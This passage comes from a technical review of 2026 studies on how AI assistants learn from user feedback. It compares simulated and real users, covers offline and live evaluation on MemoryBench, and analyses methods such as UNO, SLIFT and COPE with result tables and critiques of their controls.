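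In the other experiment, the researchers added random noise to the satisfaction scores before using them to determine the likes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 changed 56% of the scores, usually by one point. As noise increased, A-Mem and a retrieval system that matches text by meaning got much worse, while a retrieval system that matches keywords got only slightly worse. Mem0 got worse, then partly recovered at the highest noise level.

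Random errors are probably easier to handle than consistent ones, because they push in both directions and tend to cancel out over many examples. If users consistently prefer confident answers, whether or not they are correct, more feedback only reinforces the mistake. The same problem arises with systems that learn to please the people who rate them. The noise experiments do not cover consistent errors or mistaken written complaints.

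### Simulated customers and real ones

Two groups compared simulated and real users directly in 2026. Both used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent must follow company policy and update a database, for instance to process a return. A program checks the outcome. The original benchmark uses a language model as the customer, so the researchers could replace it with people and change nothing else.

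Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each retail task. From the results they selected 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates from 0% to 100%. Each participant then dealt with the same agent on four of the tasks. To measure the mismatch, the researchers averaged the difference in success rates over the difficulty levels:

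ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ |sᵢ(human) − sᵢ(simulated)|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants, the average difference was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. Some of that gap may come from selecting tasks by their failures, since an agent can fail five times partly through bad luck. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the agent succeeded with 39.0% of real customers.

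The mismatch also differed between groups. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average difference from the simulation was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. Across all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If researchers changed simulators during a study, a difference of that size could easily hide a gain from learning or be mistaken for one.

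*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on all 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ from one another. They combined six measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

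Simulated customers were easier for the agent to deal with. About 29% of real customers' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of messages from GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while real customers were polite in 15% of theirs. Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary information early, while a real customer might start with a first name and a vague problem. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with real customers and as high as 77.8% with simulated ones.

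The simulators also tended to rate the agent higher than people did on the survey that both filled in after each conversation. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance, but slightly lower for whether the agent had completed the task.

Neither group studied learning, but both sets of results are relevant to it. A system that learns from cooperative customers gets little practice in asking for missing information. Generous ratings also hide faults that real users would complain about. Subtracting a stateless control removes only part of a simulator's general leniency. If experience makes the system better at handling polite, detailed requests, the gain will look larger with simulated users than with real ones. In an on-policy test, the problem can grow because each update adapts the system further to the simulator's behavior.

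Replacing ratings with an automatic check of success does not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures. Of the conversations it had marked as successes, people judged a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Customers can be wrong, since they can't inspect the database, but a system that learns from their judgments will learn different things than one that learns from the check.

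Paid participants played the customers in both studies. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations that a model judged to be poor role-play, which may have excluded some awkward but genuine behaviour. People with a real refund at stake may be less patient than these participants.

### Making simulated users more faithful

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

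Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AutoSim*, found a similar limit with simulated users of a conversational search engine. They trained a classifier to tell simulated messages from real ones and measured its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. No prompt brought the AUC below 0.85. They then fine-tuned a small model on real users' messages. Over four rounds, the model generated several versions of each message, and they trained it further on the versions that the classifier scored as most human. The AUC fell to 0.45.

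Fine-tuning the simulator also made the evaluation more accurate on requests where real users found few relevant passages. On these requests, the prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the search results by 0.136 on nDCG, a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. Telling it to write briefly reduced the error to 0.087. The fine-tuned simulator's error was 0.014, too small to distinguish from zero. The prompted simulator wrote better queries than people do, so it did not reproduce the searches on which people fail.

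Fine-tuning doesn't always work this well. Four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the leading general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complex role-play instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues had also trained on messages from the setting they were testing, which is probably safer for anyone with access to real conversations.

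For a learning test, the simulator has to react realistically as well as write realistically. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, 2026) trained simulators to privately record a rating from 1 to 5 and a short thought before writing each message. In one example, the simulated user thinks the assistant has misunderstood the setup and gives it 2 out of 5, but writes only "try something different". They also limited the private thoughts to faults a user could notice, such as an ignored instruction. This reduces the risk of leakage, and the resulting messages are often much less informative than those a critic with a reference answer would write.

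Naous and colleagues then compared the simulators' ratings with those of real people in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulator ranked the conversations exactly as people did. Training raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 for the smallest model and from 0.34 to 0.38 for the largest, though the increase for the largest could be due to chance. The trained simulators are therefore better than prompted ones of the same size, at least among the smaller models, but they still predict poorly whether a particular user was satisfied.

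Another approach improves the description of the user. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had a model read real conversations and describe what each user wanted and how they behaved. A simulator acted out each description, and other models compared the result with the original conversation and suggested corrections. One round of corrections raised the average similarity score from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. A model assigned these scores, although the researchers checked its judgements against human preferences. They then trained a small model to write such descriptions without the corrections. Because the descriptions separate the task from the behaviour, a tester can give one person's way of complaining to a simulated user with a new request.

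### What recorded conversations offer

Several of these projects started from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between real users and ChatGPT. These users had their own reasons for asking and decided for themselves whether to complain, rephrase or leave, whereas a simulated user may be prompted to act frustrated. Their requests are also more varied than those in a customer-service benchmark.

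The collection still needs a lot of preparation. Naous and colleagues filtered out toxic and foreign-language conversations, which left 284,168 in English. They then removed duplicates and repeated prompt templates, and fewer than half remained. Without this second step, near-copies of the same request could end up in both the feedback log and the held-out set. The conversations come from real users but don't include the satisfaction ratings that Naous and colleagues needed, so they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each user's reaction from the text.

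For a learning test, the most serious limitation is that each person reacted to one particular response, as in any fixed log. A researcher can use the logged conversations unchanged in an off-policy test, but an on-policy test requires reactions to the tested system's own answers, which have to come from live users or a simulator trained on the log.

### How often people react, and who they are

Users usually say nothing about the quality of a response. Of the 238,636 WildChat turns that Naous and colleagues labelled, users criticised the assistant in 14.15% and praised it in 1.26%. The other 84.59% were labelled neutral. These include turns in which a user rephrased a request without complaining, so a neutral label does not mean the user was satisfied. How often users object depends on the setting. Naous and colleagues cite a study of people working with coding assistants in which users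 pushed back 44% of the time.

The type of feedback also matters. In the WildChat messages, criticism is about 11 times as common as praise. In the button presses that Ai and colleagues use as their model, likes are about six times as common as dislikes. These figures come from different services, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that an assistant could look unpopular in a log of written reactions and well liked in the same users' button presses.

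Simulated logs usually contain much denser feedback than real ones. In their main experiments, Ai and colleagues collected a dialogue with a simulated user for every training request. At WildChat's rates, 100 responses would receive roughly 14 criticisms and one instance of praise. A system that improves after 100 simulated dialogues might therefore need several hundred real ones, so researchers should report the number of reactions as well as conversations. When Ai and colleagues tested likes, their normal training set contained too few, so they searched all the data outside the test set and found 394 liked dialogues for the legal tasks.

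The users who react may not be typical, and the responses they react to are not typical either. Ai and colleagues report that responses with middling scores of 5 to 7 make up about 20% of all responses but only about 10% of those that get a like or a dislike. Users have stronger feelings about very good and very bad answers. A system that learns only from likes and dislikes will therefore get little feedback on the adequate but unremarkable answers it could most easily improve.

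Their curves also assume that every user is equally likely to react to a response of a given quality. They describe the original 6.5% figure as a share of users but apply it to responses. The difference matters because 65 reactions from 65 people may give a fair picture of what users want, but if three or four people produced most of them, the system is learning those people's tastes. In an accounting firm, for example, two senior partners might correct every letter while the trainees accept whatever they get. The assistant would learn to write for the partners, and its score could rise on a test that uses the partners' standards while the trainees found its letters harder to use.

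A larger log doesn't fix this, because it contains more feedback from the same people. Researchers who collect their own data can record an anonymous identifier for each user to measure how much of the feedback comes from a few users. They can also ask a random sample of the users who gave no feedback for their opinions. If the sampled users complain about different things from the volunteers, the volunteers' feedback doesn't reliably show what the other users want.

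## Running the off-policy test: feeding logged feedback in batches

A researcher with a feedback log can give the same feedback to any number of systems and compare what each one learns. Ai and colleagues did this for seven systems with memory and released their logs and code so others can repeat the test.

### From requests to scores

MemoryBench draws up to 250 requests at random from each of its datasets, holds out a fifth of them as the test set and uses the rest for training. It then pools the datasets by subject into a legal group, an academic group and an "open" group of general tasks, such as story writing and questions about television scripts. The legal group has 1,201 requests, about 960 of them for training.

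For most datasets, the log holds dialogues of up to three turns between Qwen3-8B, running without memory, and the simulated user, Qwen3-32B. Each tested system loads the log and then answers the held-out requests.

All seven systems use Qwen3-8B as their backbone and differ only in their memory. Four are plain retrieval systems, which store the log as whole dialogues or single messages and search it by keyword or by embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning). The other three, A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS, are dedicated memory systems that also reorganise what they store. The control is Qwen3-8B with no memory. Because the datasets use different scales, Ai and colleagues rescale each dataset's results to between 0 and 1 before averaging them.

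In the stepwise version, with batches of 100 dialogues, the legal log gives a learning curve of about ten points.

### Choosing the log, the order and the batch size

A shared log works well when the logging system resembles the starting point of all the tested systems, as the memoryless backbone does here. It works badly for questions that depend on background material, such as those in the Locomo and DialSim datasets. A model that cannot search this material would fail most of the questions, and the log would contain little except reports of failure. Ai and colleagues therefore made a separate log for each system on these datasets. Each log fits its system better, but a system that is good at finding facts also receives different feedback, which makes it harder to tell how well each system learns from feedback.

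The order of the log matters for some systems. Mem0 can update or delete old memories as new ones arrive, and fine-tuning on later batches can weaken what a model learned from earlier ones. A plain retrieval system ends up with the same store in any order. If the log is sorted by dataset, the curve may rise and fall with the subject of the latest batch. A researcher can avoid this by shuffling the log once, using that order for every system, and repeating the test with a few other orders. However, a log in which users' wishes change over time should stay in date order, because shuffling would mix old and new instructions.

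Batch size determines how often the researcher measures performance and, for systems that train their weights, how much data goes into each update. Smaller batches give more points on the performance curve, but each extra point requires another run through the held-out set. Batch size doesn't affect how fresh the feedback is, because the log is fixed.

A single final score may be enough to show whether the log as a whole helped, but it can mislead if performance is unstable. Ai and colleagues found that scores fluctuated considerably between batches, especially on academic and legal tasks, so a final score depends partly on where the log stops. They suggest that scores fluctuated because the systems failed to filter the feedback and because specialist feedback is harder to interpret. Chance variation in a small test set probably contributed too.

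### How little the memory systems gained

The table gives the scores after each system had loaded the whole log.

| System | Open | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory (control) | 0.652 | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Keyword search, messages | 0.572 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Keyword search, dialogues | 0.650 | 0.711 | 0.478 |
| Embedding search, messages | 0.576 | 0.705 | 0.464 |
| Embedding search, dialogues | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.481 |
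| A-Mem | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | – | 0.697 | 0.445 |
| MemoryOS | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.429 |

Mem0 has no score in the open group because it could not process the background material in a reasonable time.

Ai and colleagues write that systems with memory mostly outperformed the backbone alone. However, in these three groups, only 6 of the 20 scores with memory are higher than the control's. The best system is ahead by 0.006 on open tasks, 0.003 on academic tasks and 0.037 on legal tasks.

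Embedding search over whole dialogues leads on open tasks probably because it has better access to background material, so its lead is not good evidence of learning from feedback. It scored below the control on all four open datasets without background material. Its advantage comes mainly from Locomo, where it scored 0.573 and the control 0.376. The control had as much of the background conversation in its prompt as would fit, while the retrieval system could search all of it. In a separate experiment on the full Locomo dataset, Ai and colleagues gave the same retrieval system feedback on each question and asked it again, and its score rose by only 0.003. A better control for Locomo would be the same retrieval system with the background material loaded and the feedback left out.

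The ranking also depends on how the results are averaged. If each result is measured against the usual spread of scores on its dataset, the control comes first in the open group.

The larger lead on legal tasks comes from three datasets scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording a response reproduces in the same order. On legal questions, for example, keyword search over messages raised the score from 0.099 to 0.136. But on legal writing tasks marked by a judge model, the same system scored 6.83 out of 10, below the control's 7.07. On the court-judgment task, it did worse than the control on nine of ten measures. The system may have learned from the log what form the answers should take, but wording leaked from the reference answers could also have raised its ROUGE-L scores.

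None of the dedicated memory systems consistently beat plain retrieval. When Ai and colleagues regrouped the tasks by length, MemoryOS came first on short requests with short answers but last on long requests with long answers. They argue that these systems treat everything they receive as facts to store, whereas feedback is about how to do a task. They also point out that earlier studies tested such systems on finding facts in long texts. But even on Locomo, a task of that kind, MemoryOS scored 0.460 and A-Mem 0.415, well below the best retrieval system. All three memory systems ran with default settings, so tuning might have helped them.

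Ai and colleagues' results on repeated training requests suggest that poor generalisation does not fully explain why systems fail on new requests. Only 6 of 15 combinations of system and subject beat the control on the repeated requests, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. The two systems that store whole dialogues index each one by its request, so repeating a request should retrieve the criticism of the earlier answer. These systems still gained no more than about 0.005. Either Qwen3-8B made poor use of the criticism, perhaps because the prompt also contained four other dialogues, or the criticism was not very useful.

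### Using a small model's log to teach a larger one

The table shows the results of reusing Qwen3-8B's log for systems built on Qwen3-32B.

| | Open | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no memory | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-32B, best memory | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.495 |
| Gain over the control | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.032 |

The larger model gained more than the smaller one on open and academic tasks and slightly less on legal tasks. With the larger model, 11 of the 20 scores with memory were higher than the control.

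This tests whether a company that upgrades its model can keep using its old feedback. It seems so, at least for two models from the same family. The test does not show how much the mismatch hurts performance, because Ai and colleagues did not record a new log with Qwen3-32B for comparison. The larger model may be better at using any feedback, which could hide a loss from reading criticism of another model's mistakes. The log may also suit Qwen3-32B unusually well, because that model played the user and wrote the criticism.

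### Training on the log instead of searching it

The weak results leave open how much a system could learn from the log. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called UNO on MemoryBench, and UNO learned more from the log. Four of the researchers, including Ai, also built the benchmark.

UNO first turns each complaint into explicit rules. If a user finds a science article too technical, for instance, the rule might be to use plain language. The model then revises its original answer to follow the rules, which gives a pair of answers, one better and one worse. Next, UNO groups together dialogues with similar requests and rules.

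For each group, the model also guesses the rules from the requests alone. If its guesses are close to what users asked for, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to write the improved kind of answer directly. It keeps this adapter only if a judge model prefers its answers often enough on dialogues set aside for validation. If the guesses are far off, the feedback may be valuable new information or noise, and the model cannot distinguish the two, so UNO trains the adapter as a critic instead. The critic predicts what a user would say about a draft, and the original model revises the draft in response. UNO sends each new request to the adapter for the most similar group, or to the unchanged model if no group is close.

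Wang and colleagues tested UNO with Qwen3-8B and phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Each model learned from simulated feedback on its own initial answers. The "Without critics" version uses only the adapters that answer directly. Scores range from 0 to 100.

| Request and answer | Model | Before | UNO without critics | Full UNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, long | Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 76.4 | 77.1 |
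| Short, short | Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Long, long | Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Long, short | Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| Short, long | phi-4 | 66.7 | 69.6 | 70.7 |
| Short, short | phi-4 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 73.2 |
| Long, long | phi-4 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Long, short | phi-4 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 52.6 |

With both Qwen3-8B and phi-4, full UNO beat the original model on all four types of task, but the difference was statistically significant for only two types per model. For Qwen3-8B, these were the two types with short requests. For phi-4, they were short requests with long answers and long requests with short answers.

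The learning method mattered as much as the log. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on all of UNO's improved answers at once, without the grouping or checks. On short requests with long answers, its score fell from 74.4 to about 70. Storing the extracted rules and retrieving them for similar requests also lowered the score.

The largest gain, 6.1 points for phi-4 on long requests with short answers, falls to 0.7 without the critics. A critic makes the model write a draft, read a critique and write again, which might improve an answer even if the critic had learned nothing from users. None of the comparison methods has the untrained model criticise and revise its own drafts, so it is uncertain how much of this gain comes from the log. The gains on short requests are better evidence that the log helps, since most of them remain when the model answers in one step.

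Wang and colleagues also ran a partly live version with phi-4. The model learned from feedback on half the training requests, answered the other half with its updated policy, and then learned from the new feedback. Performance improved on most tasks as the second batch came in. They observed that the fixed log contains more complaints because a weaker model produced it, while complaints about the improved model are fewer but usually more informative.

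The test of UNO on real feedback used 1,200 conversations from WildFB, a subset of WildChat. The responses in these conversations came from other models. A judge model compared each method's new answers with the original ones, and UNO's answers won more often than those of any other method tested.

### Separating the feedback from the rest of the training

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on WildChat conversations, keeping the users' messages but replacing ChatGPT's responses with new ones from Llama. This avoids training on another company's outputs, and the recorded answers now come from the model being trained. But the users were reacting to ChatGPT, so a complaint that its answer was too vague may now follow a specific answer from Llama.

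Llama then rewrote each unsatisfactory answer to address the user's complaint. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, filtered out poor rewrites. The researchers then trained Llama to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. During training, Llama also saw a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's earlier conversations.

The most useful comparison is with a control that follows the same steps but writes each new answer without seeing the complaint or the earlier answer. In the table, the user test is how often a judge model preferred the new answer to ChatGPT's original, on held-out conversations from 100 users. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are general tests of how well a model follows instructions, also scored by a judge model.

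| | User test | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on answers from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites using feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Training on the rewrites raised the score on the user test by 19.5 points, but the control gained 13.8 points without any feedback. The complaints account for the remaining 5.7 points, a little under a third of the gain. On the general tests, they account for almost nothing. If the trained model had been compared only with the original Llama, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from user feedback.

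Much of the rest depends on the reward model. When Jin and colleagues left out the filtering, the gain on the user test shrank to 2.5 points. They interpret this as showing that real feedback is noisy and needs quality control. It also means that much of the improvement relies on quality judgements that did not come from these users.

Training on conversations from 1,268 people also gave better results than training on an equally large set from 10 people. Researchers who build a log should therefore report how many users it covers as well as its size.

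### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used real conversations without rewriting any answers. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the model this reply together with the original request, and checks how likely the model now finds each word of the recorded answer. For word yᵢ of an answer to request x, with the user's next message o, the learning signal is:

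Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the word. (Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) If the user's reply makes a word less likely, A is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write it. In this example, the unwanted words after "yes" become less likely. If the reply is about something else, such as a new arithmetic question, it barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

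The method is designed for a model learning from its own answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to 14,000 conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. They acknowledge that this biases the updates, because the model adjusts GPT's wording instead of the wording it would have chosen. An exact correction would need the probabilities that the GPT models assigned to their own words, which the log does not contain.

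The training still helped. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, first with a log of conversations selected because they contain feedback, then with a random WildChat sample of the same size. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Test | Before | Selected log | Random log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
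| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse on the difficult Arena-Hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved only a little.

To test whether the models were simply copying GPT, Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the recorded answers. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so copying doesn't explain the gains. The researchers did not train a model on the same answers with replies from unrelated conversations, which would have tested more directly whether the content of the feedback mattered.

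They also tested the method in a live loop with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. Learning one person's style is much easier than improving on general benchmarks, so this result doesn't mean that live feedback is many times more effective.

### Interpreting a gain or a flat curve

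A gain on held-out requests shows that a system can use recorded feedback to answer new requests better, if the control differs only in the feedback. This result is useful to a company that already has a log and wants to choose a learning method. It does not show whether the system will keep improving once deployed, or how fast, because a live system might receive fewer and different complaints as it gets better.

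A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the log may contain little useful feedback, the feedback may not fit the tested system, or the system may be unable to use it. Trying a different method on a similar log can help distinguish these causes. UNO's gains on short requests suggest that MemoryBench's simulated feedback contains something to learn, so the memory systems' poor results are at least partly due to the systems themselves. These results do not show that the memory systems would also fail with feedback on their current answers.

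When the log comes from the system's own initial answers, outdated feedback cannot explain a curve that is flat from the first batch. If the curve rises and later falls, the cause could be outdated feedback, forgetting, or a memory crowded with irrelevant entries. To test for outdated feedback, the researcher can return to the point where the curve turned, collect new feedback on the updated system's answers, and check whether performance rises again.

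## Running the on-policy test: collecting feedback on the updated system

Collecting new feedback after every update, rather than only when the learning curve turns down, keeps the feedback current. But each system then produces its own training data, so the researcher has to settle more details in advance to keep the results comparable.

### The loop in MemoryBench

Ai and colleagues first load any background material into the system's memory. At each step, they draw 100 training requests at random, and the system stores the resulting dialogues, which last up to three turns. They score the system on the whole held-out test set before the next draw.

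The 100 dialogues in a step all involve the same version of the system, because it updates only after the last one. But a retrieval system also keeps the dialogues from earlier steps. After ten steps it holds 1,000 dialogues, and only the last 100 involve the version just replaced. A search can return a complaint about behavior the system dropped long ago, as it can in the off-policy test. To find out how much fresh feedback a memory system uses, researchers should check which dialogues it retrieves as well as when those dialogues were collected.

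Ai and colleagues plot on-policy learning curves for open, academic and legal tasks but don't discuss them, and they base their conclusions about memory systems on the off-policy runs. The curves cover only systems that could finish in less than a day, since some of the others would have needed days or weeks. This limit favours systems that store dialogues quickly, even if they learn little from them.

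### How often to update

The number of responses between updates determines how close a test is to the on-policy or off-policy protocol. Suppose the system gives N responses in total and updates after every B of them. The first B responses come from the system before it has learned anything, so B/N of the feedback is about the untrained system. If B equals N, there is only one batch, and the test is the off-policy protocol with the system's own log. As B gets smaller, more of the feedback is about versions that have already learned something.

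In a ten-step MemoryBench run, 10% of the feedback is about the untrained model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested its training method, SLIFT, with two batches of equal size, so half of the feedback was about the untrained model. That test is about halfway between the off-policy and on-policy protocols, although its second batch is on-policy. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) updated a personal assistant 51 times, so 2% of its feedback was about the untrained model.

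Frequent updates matter only if they change the answers. Li and colleagues derive a limit on the harm that old responses can do to a method like theirs, which adjusts the probabilities a model gives to each word:

‖g(log) − g(fresh)‖ ≤ 2G · D

Here g(log) and g(fresh) are the updates to the model's weights computed from logged and fresh responses, and G is the largest update from any partial response. D measures how much the distribution of partial responses in the log differs from the current model's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A log therefore stays useful as long as the model has changed little. When D is large, the error may be large or small.

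A simpler check is to have the original and updated systems answer the same 50 requests and compare the complaints. If users complain about the same things in both systems, updating more often would help little.

Real users react so rarely that a small batch may contain only a handful of reactions, and a few unusual users could then steer the update. Researchers who work with real users should set the batch size by the number of reactions, not the number of responses.

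### What to keep the same between runs

Ai and colleagues do not say whether a training request can repeat in a later step. If it can, ten random draws of 100 from the roughly 960 legal training requests would cover only about 640 different ones, while the stepwise off-policy test goes through the whole log without repeats. A difference between the two curves could then come partly from the greater variety of requests in the off-policy test. Using the same requests in the same order in both tests avoids this.

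Researchers should report results on repeated requests separately, because a retrieval system can look up its earlier dialogue about the same request.

The choice of users depends on what the system should learn. If the same people return in every batch, the system can learn their individual tastes, and the test should use new requests from those people. A test of general improvement needs people who gave no feedback during the run. Researchers can keep a simulated population fixed, whereas in a live service the users and their requests change on their own.

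The user simulator and its prompts, the held-out requests, the scoring model and the settings for generating answers should also stay fixed, as should the scoring scale. Ai and colleagues rescale scores using each dataset's minimum and maximum from their off-policy runs with Qwen3-8B, and they use the same values in all other experiments. If they recalculated these values at every step, a curve could stay flat while every system improved.

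The system must not learn from the test. A system with a live memory may save every conversation by default, including its answers to held-out requests. Li and colleagues prevent this by freezing each memory before evaluation.

Before each run, the researcher should restore the system's original weights and memory. Each repeated run has to go through the whole loop of answering, collecting feedback and updating. Two runs of the same system can diverge after one different answer, because that answer draws different feedback, which leads to a different update. Scoring the final system several times would miss this variation. Within a run, the system normally keeps everything it has learned. A researcher who wants to clear part of its memory should schedule this in advance for all systems.

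### SLIFT: a prepared log, then fresh feedback

Users often make several points in one message. SLIFT separates these points and sorts them into three groups. A "Fix" is something every valid answer to the original request needs, such as a corrected fact. A "Spec" is an optional improvement, such as an analogy from cooking. A "Null" is a point the model can't reliably learn from, for example because the user has moved on to an unrelated poem.

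SLIFT then trains two adapters. The Generalist learns from the Fixes and writes the answer. The Specialist learns from the Specs to recognize when an answer needs an optional improvement. It reads the Generalist's answer and either approves it or suggests changes, which the Generalist makes in a single revision.

For the two-round test, Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and MemoryBench, with Qwen3.6-Plus as the simulated user. They split the training requests in half. In the first round, each method trained the model on a prepared log of feedback on the original model's answers to the first half. In the second round, the updated model answered the second half, and the method trained it again using feedback on those answers. Li and colleagues scored the model on the same test set after each round.

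They compared SLIFT with ordinary fine-tuning on revised answers and with SDPO, the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used to learn from a user's next message. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over five runs. The last column comes from the main experiment, in which each method trained on a prepared log for all the requests at once.

| Method | Start | After prepared log | After fresh feedback | Whole prepared log at once |
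|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.17 | 49.75 | 50.08 | 48.63 |
| SDPO | 49.17 | 50.05 | 50.55 | 49.56 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 49.17 | 52.72 | 54.34 | 51.88 |
| SLIFT | 49.17 | 53.08 | 54.86 | 55.85 |

SLIFT gained 3.91 points in the first round and 1.78 in the second. The other methods also improved in both rounds, but always by less in the second. The gains had standard deviations of about 0.2 between runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

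However, the second-round gain does not show that fresh feedback works better than old feedback, because in that round the model also trained on requests it had not seen in training before. Feedback on the original model's answers to those requests might have helped just as much.

Li and colleagues could have measured the value of fresh feedback by copying each model after the first round and training the two copies differently on the second half of the requests. One copy would have used the log already prepared for the main experiment, and the other would have used fresh feedback. They could then have compared the two copies' final scores.

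The last column of the table is a poor substitute for this comparison because the two experiments seem to differ in something other than the age of the feedback. Full SLIFT scored about one point higher with the whole prepared log than after the two rounds, while the other three methods scored lower. But those three also scored higher after half the prepared log than after all of it, before they had received any fresh feedback. The Specialist's contribution was also larger with the whole log (4.0 points) than after the two rounds (0.5).

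The test shows that SLIFT can keep improving from feedback on its own updated answers. SLIFT also stayed ahead of the other methods, although its lead in the second round may partly reflect the feedback its answers received.

Real users would probably have given the system less useful feedback. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether feedback was relevant, well founded, specific and possible to act on. The first feedback on a request met all four conditions for 97.0% of the MemoryBench requests, but for only 50.4% of requests in a log of real conversations. After they adjusted for differences in the tasks, the figures were 96.7% and 54.0%.

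### COPE: 51 updates with occasional feedback

Cao and colleagues simulated 256 users, each with hidden preferences in 17 areas of life. For each user, the assistant handled one task per area in alphabetical order, then went through the areas again with new tasks. It updated after every task, using the responses to all 256 users. After three rounds, or 51 tasks per user, the researchers tested it on a fourth. The test tasks were new but involved only preferences that had already come up.

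The simulated users gave a written comment and a score with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. At the lowest rate, each user commented about 13 times in 51 tasks. Occasional feedback is closer to real use than feedback on every answer, although real users do not choose at random when to comment.

COPE gives each user a small set of numbers, called an embedding, which the model reads before the request. It trains the embedding to predict the user's written comments and the model to predict the user's score for an answer. When a user gives no feedback, COPE uses the predicted score as the reward instead of a real one. A separate model checks whether the answer is complete, and an incomplete answer gets no reward.

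The table gives average test scores out of 10 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Each score is the personalisation score multiplied by a completeness score of 0 or 1.

| Method | 25% feedback | 50% feedback | 75% feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.36 | 2.36 | 2.36 |
| Keyword retrieval | 3.08 | 3.09 | 3.11 |
| Written user profile | 3.57 | 3.65 | 3.69 |
| Written profile and training | 4.45 | 4.47 | 4.69 |
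| COPE | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.74 |
| COPE and keyword retrieval | 5.08 | 5.23 | 5.36 |

COPE almost doubled the original model's score, but not all of that improvement came from user feedback. The completeness check rewarded or penalised every answer, even when the user gave no feedback, and completeness rose quickly over the first 20 updates. A control trained only on the completeness check would show how much of the gain comes from that check. To judge the embeddings, the method that combines a written profile with training is a better comparison than the original model, because it uses the same kinds of reward as COPE. COPE scored 0.05 to 0.22 points higher than that method.

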